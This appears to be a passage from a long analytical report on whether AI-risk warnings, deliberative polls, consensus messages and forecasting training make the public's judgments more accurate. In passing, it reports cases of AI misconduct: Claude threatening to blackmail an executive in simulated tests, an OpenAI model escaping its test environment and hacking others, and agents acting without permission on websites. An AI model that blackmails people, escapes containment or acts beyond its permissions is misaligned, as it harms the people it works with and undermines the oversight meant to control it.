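| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
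| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, about three would reach the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of its range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3% of the range and could be due to chance.

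One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the significance threshold. The third study, which was larger, found a slight rise. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which weakly supports the distraction theory and doesn't refute it. The theory is also partly about where politicians and journalists direct their attention, which a survey of people who have just read five headlines can't measure.

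The results are even less informative about calibration, because respondents to the capability question estimated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Someone could reasonably say that the world's nuclear weapons are capable of ending civilisation and still doubt that they ever will, so a higher answer doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent thought the problem was more likely to happen.

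Participants also rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes roughly the same as that of immediate harms, though most people would surely agree that human extinction is worse than a wave of false news stories. A scale that stops at 10 can't show how large that difference is, so multiplying these ratings by likelihood would badly understate how much a catastrophe matters.

In the first study, the headlines about existential risks also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. A story about machines escaping human control is poor evidence about biased hiring software, so some participants may have been answering from a general sense that AI is bad. The effect was weaker in the third study, so it may not be real.

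### Seven pages instead of five headlines

Longer reading can change people's views more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied wording. Critics have long complained that phrases like "the model thinks" give people a false idea of what AI is. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of published articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half the readers got a version edited to make the system sound human, and the rest got one with as little of that language as possible. For example, one version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

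The study had 815 participants, not counting people who failed a reading test. The human-sounding language made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the evidence on the remaining one was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading such phrases.

To check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind, they also gave a separate group of 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report on simulated tests in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

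These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. Its Bayes factor was 147,324, which means the data were that many times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. But a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of a change, which here was less than half a point.

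Hou and colleagues' results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. Agreement fell slightly even after seven pages about catastrophe, with declines in every group, probably because they asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier questions were easy to agree with, such as whether AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included whether humans may be unable to switch advanced AI off.

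Comparing the Doomsday readers with the others is a fairer test, because the researchers assigned the packets at random and everyone answered the same questions. The table makes this comparison using the paper's average scores, weighted by group size.

| Change after reading | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
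| Safety testing is effective | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

Based on this comparison, the packet probably increased worry about losing control. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it shrinks to about 0.2 points if we compare the Doomsday readers only with people who read about chatbots.

Reading the packet didn't make people more likely overall to expect AI to replace doctors, teachers and other workers. That is encouraging, because it suggests that they became more worried about the subjects they had read about, not about everything. But it doesn't show that their new views were more accurate. The packet presented only the alarming side, and articles by sceptics might have moved the same people just as far the other way.

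### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and then the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

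Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimated probability of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the paper reports the middle of the band. If the median is near the edge of a band, a few people moving up one band can raise it by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

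People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Field similarly found that short readings on AI safety didn't significantly change AI experts' beliefs.

That is roughly how people would respond if they were updating well, because an argument is evidence only to someone who hasn't already taken it into account. But a persuasive bad argument would produce the same pattern, since newcomers wouldn't know the usual replies. Ten experts are also far too few to establish much. And people rated their own familiarity after the talk, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known beforehand.

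The event had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from spending an hour thinking about extinction. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure, but someone who enjoyed the talk may still want to answer in its favor. Also, 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey have no matching second survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the measured rise is too large.

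The self-selected audience also started at 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question. Moving from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band makes an answer more accurate only if the true probability is above about 60%, and few published estimates are that high. The Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. That assumption should raise their estimates, but nobody has shown that it should raise them that far.

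The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and the rise was steepest among people new to the subject. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity, but we would equally expect it from people who had heard one side argued well. A newcomer who has spent an hour on a question that has divided specialists for years has little reason to feel much surer of their estimate, even though they have reason to change it.

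### The argument about music

A better test of judgment is whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal series of polls with about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or take away most of its power, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%.

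One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. Only two arguments did less to raise their estimates of extinction risk, so its content made some difference to them. Overall, though, it performed much like the real arguments, even though it had no bearing on extinction and should not have changed anyone's estimate.

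In an earlier round, the researchers had listed counterarguments under each argument, and this reversed the result. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate and only seven raised it, even though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. Estimates rose at Harvard, where the speaker could answer each objection. Which side speaks last may matter a good deal, and one reader of AI Impacts' results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to test this.

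The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at increasing worry. It told people that experts thought there was a substantial chance of extinction, for example 5%. The same reader plausibly suggested that 5% sounded low to participants and lowered their estimates, which already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

If that is right, the warning that caused the least worry may have been the most accurate, though anyone judging the warnings by that measure would discard it. Someone who first estimates the risk at 24%, learns that experts put it at about 5% and drops to 15% has responded sensibly to the best evidence they were given.

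AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, and they weren't carefully checked. People also gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons that included "under 1%". Even so, larger studies should copy the polls' use of a dummy argument.

### Fear works better when people can act

Health researchers have spent decades studying fear appeals, which are frightening messages used mostly to get people to stop smoking, drink less or accept vaccines. The main theory, the extended parallel process model, holds that people who feel threatened ask themselves whether they can do anything about the threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that they consider both whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it.

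People who feel threatened and think they can do something about it tend to deal with the danger, for example by booking a vaccination. People who feel threatened but helpless tend to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics think they mostly provoke defensive reactions and rarely succeed, while supporters think they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which fear appeals based on one particular theory had positive effects on health behaviour.

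*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes towards vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

AI is a hard case for a fear appeal because people can't protect their families from an AI catastrophe with anything as simple as a tetanus injection. The theory predicts that some people who hear a warning about extinction and feel helpless will decide that the danger is exaggerated. None of the AI experiments described here tested this directly. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics could also cause a backlash, but its data don't show whether such comparisons put people off.

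If the theory is correct, fear appeals can also distort people's estimates. Whether people can do anything about a danger is no evidence of how likely it is. Yet they may dismiss a real threat because they feel helpless, which makes them less accurate, or accept a threat because a leaflet offered a petition to sign, which is an equally bad reason to change their minds.

Vaccine researchers can ignore this problem because they already know which behaviour they want. Decades of medical evidence support vaccination, so a message that leads more people to get vaccinated has worked. Nobody has comparable evidence for the right level of worry about AI.

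### Choosing warnings by their results

Campaigners often measure success by how many people become concerned. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, 100 people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. Asking people whether a warning has made them more concerned invites them to say yes. Earlier studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, had a similar weakness. In *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication*, every participant saw the warning, so there was no comparison group. The follow-up, *AI X-risk in the news*, added a scale of concern from 0 to 10.

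Other campaigners think warnings about extinction are the wrong place to start. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, gives three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of very rapid AI progress seem unbelievable. And they don't easily engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper recommends talking about jobs, children and relationships instead, to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

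Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them in a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

Because this method forces people to choose, it ranks messages well but can't show how well any of them works. One theme has to come last even if all six are very persuasive. The study also didn't measure whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

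The psychological explanation is less well supported than the ranking. The paper praises *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, for changing public opinion. According to the paper, viewers could relate to the subject because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be true, but a film about the death of millions should still have failed if people simply avoid reminders of death.

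Extinction also came last in a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, reports that the lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition.

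Both studies suggest that warnings about extinction are bad at getting people to act, but their results differ on warnings about jobs, which ranked first in the American test and scored only moderately in the British one. These results don't contradict Hoes and Gilardi's. A warning can make someone think AI is more dangerous without getting them to sign a petition, perhaps because signing seems unlikely to prevent extinction.

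Neither study was meant to find out which message gives people the most accurate picture. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promises strategies that campaigners can use immediately. Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise people, and they recommend using the availability heuristic. They describe how a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and conclude that such vivid stories are useful for raising AI's salience "regardless of how common they may be".

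This is the same bias that led people to overestimate deaths from tornadoes. A campaigner may have good reasons to use it, because a policy can be right even if its supporters misjudge the danger. But the campaign would give people a less accurate idea of which AI harms are common, and if it worked, later polls would record the result as public concern.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reports on focus groups from July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. This order is persuasive because each step makes the next seem more natural. But while the model's escape is some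 evidence that AI will escape human control, data centres and lost jobs are not, and listeners should give the escape the same weight whether they hear about it first or second.

### Stories that bring a risk closer

Fiction and film can make a remote danger feel real. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments with a system that helps people write a personalised story about a policy risk. Using the system made distant risks feel closer than a standard text did. Each experiment compared the system with only one text, so the researchers can't say whether the personal details, the opening scenario or the act of writing caused the effect.

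People can feel close to a risk and still misjudge it. Vivid details can make a story more believable even though they make it less probable, which is the conjunction fallacy that YouGov suspected in its extinction poll. A story can help someone who has never thought through how a job loss would affect their family, but it doesn't show how likely the loss is.

Films reach many more people than experiments do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat of superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views. No published study appears to have measured the film's effect on its viewers' beliefs.

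### Good news by the same standard

Promoting AI can mislead people as easily as alarm can. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group only headlines about AI's benefits, but in their article they focus on the warnings and report no effect size for the positive headlines. The best comparison of positive and negative messages comes from an experiment on a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about how AI can save energy, one about how much energy it uses, or nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. People who read nothing gave an average rating of about 9. The text about saving energy raised this by 21 points, and the text about energy use lowered it by 29.

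Both texts described real effects, but they can't both have moved people closer to the truth about AI's overall impact. If the right answer is near 9, both made their readers less accurate. If it is well above or below 9, one text made its readers more accurate and the other made them less so. An honest company or campaigner could therefore mislead people by presenting only one side of AI's effects.

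Some of the effects went beyond what the evidence in the texts justified. Readers of the positive text, which was about saving energy in buildings, became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, though the text gave them no reason to buy one. Readers of the negative text, which was about AI's high electricity use, became about 11 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, though electricity use is only a small part of what AI might do to humanity.

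The result for confidence was the opposite of Harvard's. People who read either text rated themselves four to five points less informed about AI and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the participants hadn't previously considered that AI might both use and save energy. If so, they had good reason to feel less sure, because the subject was more complicated than they had thought.

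In the 2026 study *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, participants read positive or negative newspaper articles about working with robots and rated the positive ones as far more reassuring. The researchers took this as a sign that the articles had shaped people's views. But participants were rating the articles, so these ratings alone show only that readers noticed the tone.

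Organisations that want people to use AI also have a goal other than accuracy. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, based on a 2025 survey of 3,727 British adults, discusses how the government can improve attitudes to AI and build "justified trust" so that people adopt it faster. The trust needs to be justified because trusting a system that doesn't deserve it is also a calibration error. A campaign that made people trust every AI product equally would speed up adoption but make them worse at judging which products are safe.

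### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether they attributed each text to a scientist or a journalist. This affected only one of the many outcomes, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge.

People may still take the source into account. Neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious reason to lie about how much electricity AI uses, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Including a company that sells AI would have made for a harder test. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

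Distrust is reasonable if it depends on how likely the messenger was to say the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose a company would call its product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. Its reassurance should multiply a customer's odds that the product is safe by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A warning from a campaigner who would almost certainly call the product dangerous either way should also barely change those odds.

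Messages that go against the messenger's interests deserve more weight. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, it risked driving customers away. The disclosure may also have helped its reputation for caution, but a company would have had little reason to invent such an incident.

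## What helps non-experts judge AI risk better?

Practice in forecasting has the best evidence, because researchers have compared trained forecasters' predictions with real events. Those events were mostly political, and few involved AI. Group discussion, statements about what experts think and clearer numbers can each correct particular mistakes, but no published study appears to show that any of them makes people's beliefs about AI risk more accurate overall.

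### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, send participants a briefing with arguments on both sides, and put them into small groups to talk. The groups agree on questions for a panel of experts, and participants then take the survey again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, lasts longer and ends with recommendations. In one, 60 randomly selected Belgians met for three weekends and produced nine key messages (Davies, 2024, *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*). In another, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals in November 2025 (EPFL AI Center, 2026, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*).

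Many deliberative polls have a control group that answers the surveys before and after the event but doesn't attend. This makes the polls more informative than a list of proposals, which can't show whether the people who wrote it judge risk any better than before.

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues ran a deliberative poll in Norway in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out (*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024). It covered three government uses of AI: deciding where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. The study's supplement (*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, 2024) reports results for 118 participants and 89 controls. Compared with the controls, participants' support rose by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. On parole, their average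 rose from 3.6, slightly opposed, to 4.5, slightly in favour, while the controls stayed at about 3.5.

These changes are large for this field. They cover about 15% of the scale, roughly twice as much as Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines moved people on their own scale. But Arnesen and colleagues measured knowledge by asking people how much they knew, so the results show that participants felt better informed and liked the idea more. They don't show whether AI makes good parole decisions, and it may not.

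Meta commissioned a much larger poll with Stanford University in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) covers 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in four countries, who rated 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with 10 as the highest rating. The table shows the largest shift in each country after subtracting the change among the controls.

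| Country | Participants | Controls | Proposal | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | −1.15 |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +1.01 |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.99 |
| United States | 393 | 238 | Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | −0.60 |

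Americans, Brazilians and Spaniards all became more opposed to secret use of past conversations and more favourable to open use that people could undo. This is encouraging because they distinguished a riskier version of a feature from a safer one, rather than becoming more or less favourable to AI in general. But the American evidence is thin, because only four of the 38 proposals showed a statistically significant shift there, and about two would be expected to by chance.

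Chang and colleagues also gave participants a short test, which comes closer to measuring accuracy. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to make things up) rose from 34% to 50%, and the share of German participants from 40% to 60%. "Don't know" answers fell as scores rose, so people seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more than they corrected false beliefs. Half the Americans still didn't know the answer after a weekend on the subject, even though it was in their briefing. The published scores cover only participants, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice.

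Participants also became more positive about AI, even as more of them recognized one of its faults. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine points, depending on the country. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by over 11 points in Spain and the United States.

It is harder to say whether participants were right to change their minds. After the 2023 forum, more people agreed that chatbots will make people feel less lonely, with a rise of nearly 11 points in Spain. A year later, Meta and Stanford held another forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 900 participants and 1,000 controls. This time a nearly identical statement lost support, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the polling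 team. The countries were different, so both results could reflect good judgment about local conditions. They could also reflect what the briefings and experts emphasised that year.

Low attendance is a further weakness. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which uses data from the 2023 forum, reports that the organisers randomly assigned people to the event or the control group. But only 39% of those invited turned up, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to persuasion than people willing to complete a survey. In Norway, the organisers drew a random sample of 24,001 people and ended up with 207. Of those, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample.

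Deliberation can also change how sure people are. In *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies*, Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues (2026) brought randomly recruited Norwegians together online to discuss ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and the participants became more confident in their assessments. Greater confidence is an improvement only if those assessments also became more accurate.

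### Who writes the briefing?

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the briefing, the experts and the questions, so they could steer participants without saying anything false. This objection is most serious when the organiser sells the product. *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. In November 2025, a forum on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India involved Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that people were cautious about using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards such as the user's final approval. That view may well be sensible, but it also suits companies that want to sell agents.

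The organisers reply that outsiders check the material. According to CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the 2025 briefings for balance and accuracy. In the 2023 forum, participants also put their own questions to panels of competing experts, so they could ask about things the briefing had left out.

This answers the charge of slanted facts well, but it doesn't address the choice of topic. The 2023 forum asked how chatbots should treat their users, which takes for granted that companies will keep building them. A participant who thought development should slow down had no proposal to vote for. Organisers can choose other topics. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about automated decisions. The poll covered the legal responsibilities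 of the companies that develop and use these systems. It had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, plus a smaller Colorado sample.

A balanced briefing on catastrophic risk is also hard to define. If published estimates run from under 0.01% to 70%, giving each end half the pages would make the extremes look more common than they are. Researchers could test how much the briefing matters by having rival teams write two versions that both pass outside vetting, then giving each version to a random half of the groups. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, neither result would count as the public's considered view.

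### Telling people what experts think

Climate researchers developed a much simpler method, the consensus message. Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but many people think they are divided. A consensus message corrects this in one sentence, typically by stating that 97% of climate scientists agree.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested such messages on 10,527 people. The standard message reduced misperceptions of scientists' agreement by nearly half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for so short a text. Its effect on worry was about a tenth as large and might have been zero, and it didn't directly increase support for public action. This is still a good result for calibration, because people's beliefs moved towards the truth about something researchers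 can check.

Expert opinion on AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the 97% consensus on climate change. AI researchers' estimates vary so widely that any single number would hide most of what they think. The 97% is also the share of scientists who accept a claim, while the AI researchers' median of 5% is a probability. Someone used to hearing about climate science could easily take "experts say 5%" to mean that 95% of experts see no danger.

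Experts agree on some narrower claims, which a message could include. For example, most of the experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Anyone reporting this honestly would have to add that the survey was small and that many of the same experts thought such risks were generally overstated, and these caveats would make the message hard to use as a slogan.

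It would be better to tell people how the experts' answers are spread out, since this affects how they should respond to news. Suppose all ten experts in one field put a risk at 5%, while in another field nine say 0.1% and one says 49%. The average is 5% in both, so someone who trusts each expert equally should start out equally worried. But in the second field, strong evidence that the lone expert is right should raise their estimate to nearly 49%, and strong evidence against that expert should lower it to nearly 0.1%. Someone who knows only the average won't see why a single incident could change the estimate so much.

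### What "unlikely" means

Many experts call a catastrophe "unlikely" or "a real possibility" without giving a number, and leave the audience to work out what probability they mean.

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to fix the meanings of such words by defining "unlikely" in its reports as a chance of no more than 33% and "very unlikely" as no more than 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences from the reports to people in 24 countries. Readers tended to take "very likely" as less likely than the panel meant, and "very unlikely" as more likely. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range. A key at the front of a report isn't enough, because people still interpret the words in their own way as they read.

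Even a reader who follows the IPCC's scale exactly, on which "very unlikely" means a 0–10% chance, can badly misjudge the risk from AI. If an expert thinks the chance of extinction is 0.4% and calls it "very unlikely", the reader may assume a chance close to 10%, about 25 times the expert's estimate.

People give very different estimates depending on whether they answer in percentages or odds, and they also misjudge the numbers they read. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin et al., 2011) found that a risk written as "1 in" some number seems larger than the same risk written with a bigger numerator. Anyone comparing risks should therefore use the same denominator throughout. For example, the Persuasion Tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI can be written as about 4 in 1,000 for superforecasters and 30 in 1,000 for AI experts.

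Experts may also keep quiet about uncertainty because they fear losing people's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, to test whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, they report that people noticed the uncertainty but lost only a little trust in the numbers and their source. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was put into words, and a numerical range reduced it little.

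That result is reassuring about margins of error, but the main uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from disagreement among experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. People who describe AI risk honestly will therefore probably lose some trust, though some of that trust was misplaced if audiences had trusted them because they seemed to know the answer.

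### Practice with feedback

*Developing expert political judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a training trial in the forecasting tournament that produced most of LEAP's superforecasters. The organisers randomly gave some volunteers a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events have happened and to average several estimates. Over four years of forecasts about world politics, trained people's Brier scores (average squared errors) were 6% to 11% lower than untrained people's.

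With training, an untrained forecaster who scored 0.20 would have improved to between about 0.178 and 0.188. That gain is modest but remarkable for an hour's work, and none of the warnings or discussions described so far has been shown to produce a similar one. People who practised more also did better, but this is weaker evidence because keen forecasters choose to practise. The volunteers were graduates interested in politics, so the training might help people who have never thought in percentages less, or it might help them more because they have more room to improve.

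It seems training could fix some of the public's mistakes about AI. LEAP's public participants expected AI to take about ten years to get from three-hour software tasks to eight-hour ones. Anyone who had learned to check the past rate of progress first would have started from an estimate of about six months and needed a reason to raise it to ten years.

Rare events are much harder to practise on. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. The error adds this much to the expected Brier score:

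(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds about 0.00008 to a forecaster's expected penalty. Saying 50% when the true chance is 40% adds 0.01, over 120 times as much. Practice scored this way gives people almost no reason to learn the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, although that difference changes the expected number of deaths tenfold. Other scoring rules punish extreme errors more severely, but only when the rare event happens. A forecaster who answers 0% to a hundred independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance, has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of a perfect record.

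Forecasting training might help by teaching people to check their own reasoning. A trained forecaster should notice if they have given extinction a higher chance by 2030 than by 2040. Breaking a catastrophe into steps can also help, but it can mislead. Six steps with a 50% chance each multiply to 1.6%, which is far too low if the disaster could skip some of the steps or happen in another way. Starting from past frequency helps least, since AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale. Experts and proven forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament largely agreed about the near future but still disagreed about 2100, which is a reason not to expect too much from these techniques.

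### A direct test of calibration

Researchers could use the tournament's method to test whether a warning about AI makes people's forecasts more accurate. They would randomly assign people to receive a warning, a balanced briefing or nothing. Everyone would then rate their concern and estimate the probability that each of several events will happen within six months. The events might include Goldman Sachs' count of layoffs blamed on AI passing 250,000 by the end of June 2027, or an AI company disclosing a new case of an agent acting without permission on a real website. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers would compare the groups' Brier scores.

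The figures in the following example are invented. Half the participants start out relaxed about AI and half start out worried. There are 20 questions about possible harms, and eight of the harms happen. Everyone in the same row gives the same answers.

| Starting attitude | What they read | Concern (0–10) | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Nothing | 3.5 | 20% | 0.280 |
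| Relaxed | Warning | 4.5 | 35% | 0.243 |
| Relaxed | Balanced briefing | 3.9 | 39% | 0.195 |
| Worried | Nothing | 6.2 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Worried | Warning | 7.2 | 65% | 0.303 |
| Worried | Balanced briefing | 5.9 | 44% | 0.196 |

People who read nothing or the warning give every question the same probability. For the relaxed people who read the warning, the score is

0.4 × (1 − 0.35)² + 0.6 × 0.35² ≈ 0.243

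The warning raises concern by exactly one point in both groups, but it makes only the relaxed group more accurate. That group expects too few harms, so the warning brings its estimates closer to the 40% that happened. The worried group already expects too many, so its estimates move further away. In an ordinary survey experiment that measured only concern, the warning would look equally effective in both groups. Averaged over everyone, the warning makes the score slightly worse, from 0.265 to 0.273, even though it helps half the people who read it.

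The briefing barely changes how concerned people are, yet it improves accuracy most. In the relaxed group, people who read it assign a 45% probability to the harms that happen and 35% to the ones that don't. In the worried group, they assign 50% and 40%. Unlike the warning, the briefing taught people something about which harms are more likely. A real briefing might not do this, and the experiment would show that too.

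Twenty questions would not be enough. If one bad month had caused four more of the harms, for 12 in total, the warned half of the worried group would have scored 0.243 and the unwarned half 0.250, and the warning would have appeared to help. Adding participants doesn't solve this, because they are all forecasting the same events. The researchers would need a hundred or more questions on unrelated subjects, and several rounds in different years. They should also include harms the warning doesn't cover, to see whether it raises those forecasts too, and some good outcomes, so that people can't score well just by predicting the worst. Asking for new forecasts a month later would show whether any improvement lasts.

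Most of what such a study needs already exists. LEAP has about 1,400 public participants who are used to giving probabilities, enough for more than 450 in each of the three conditions. They are more engaged than most Americans, so researchers would have to repeat the study with a random sample before applying the results to the whole public.
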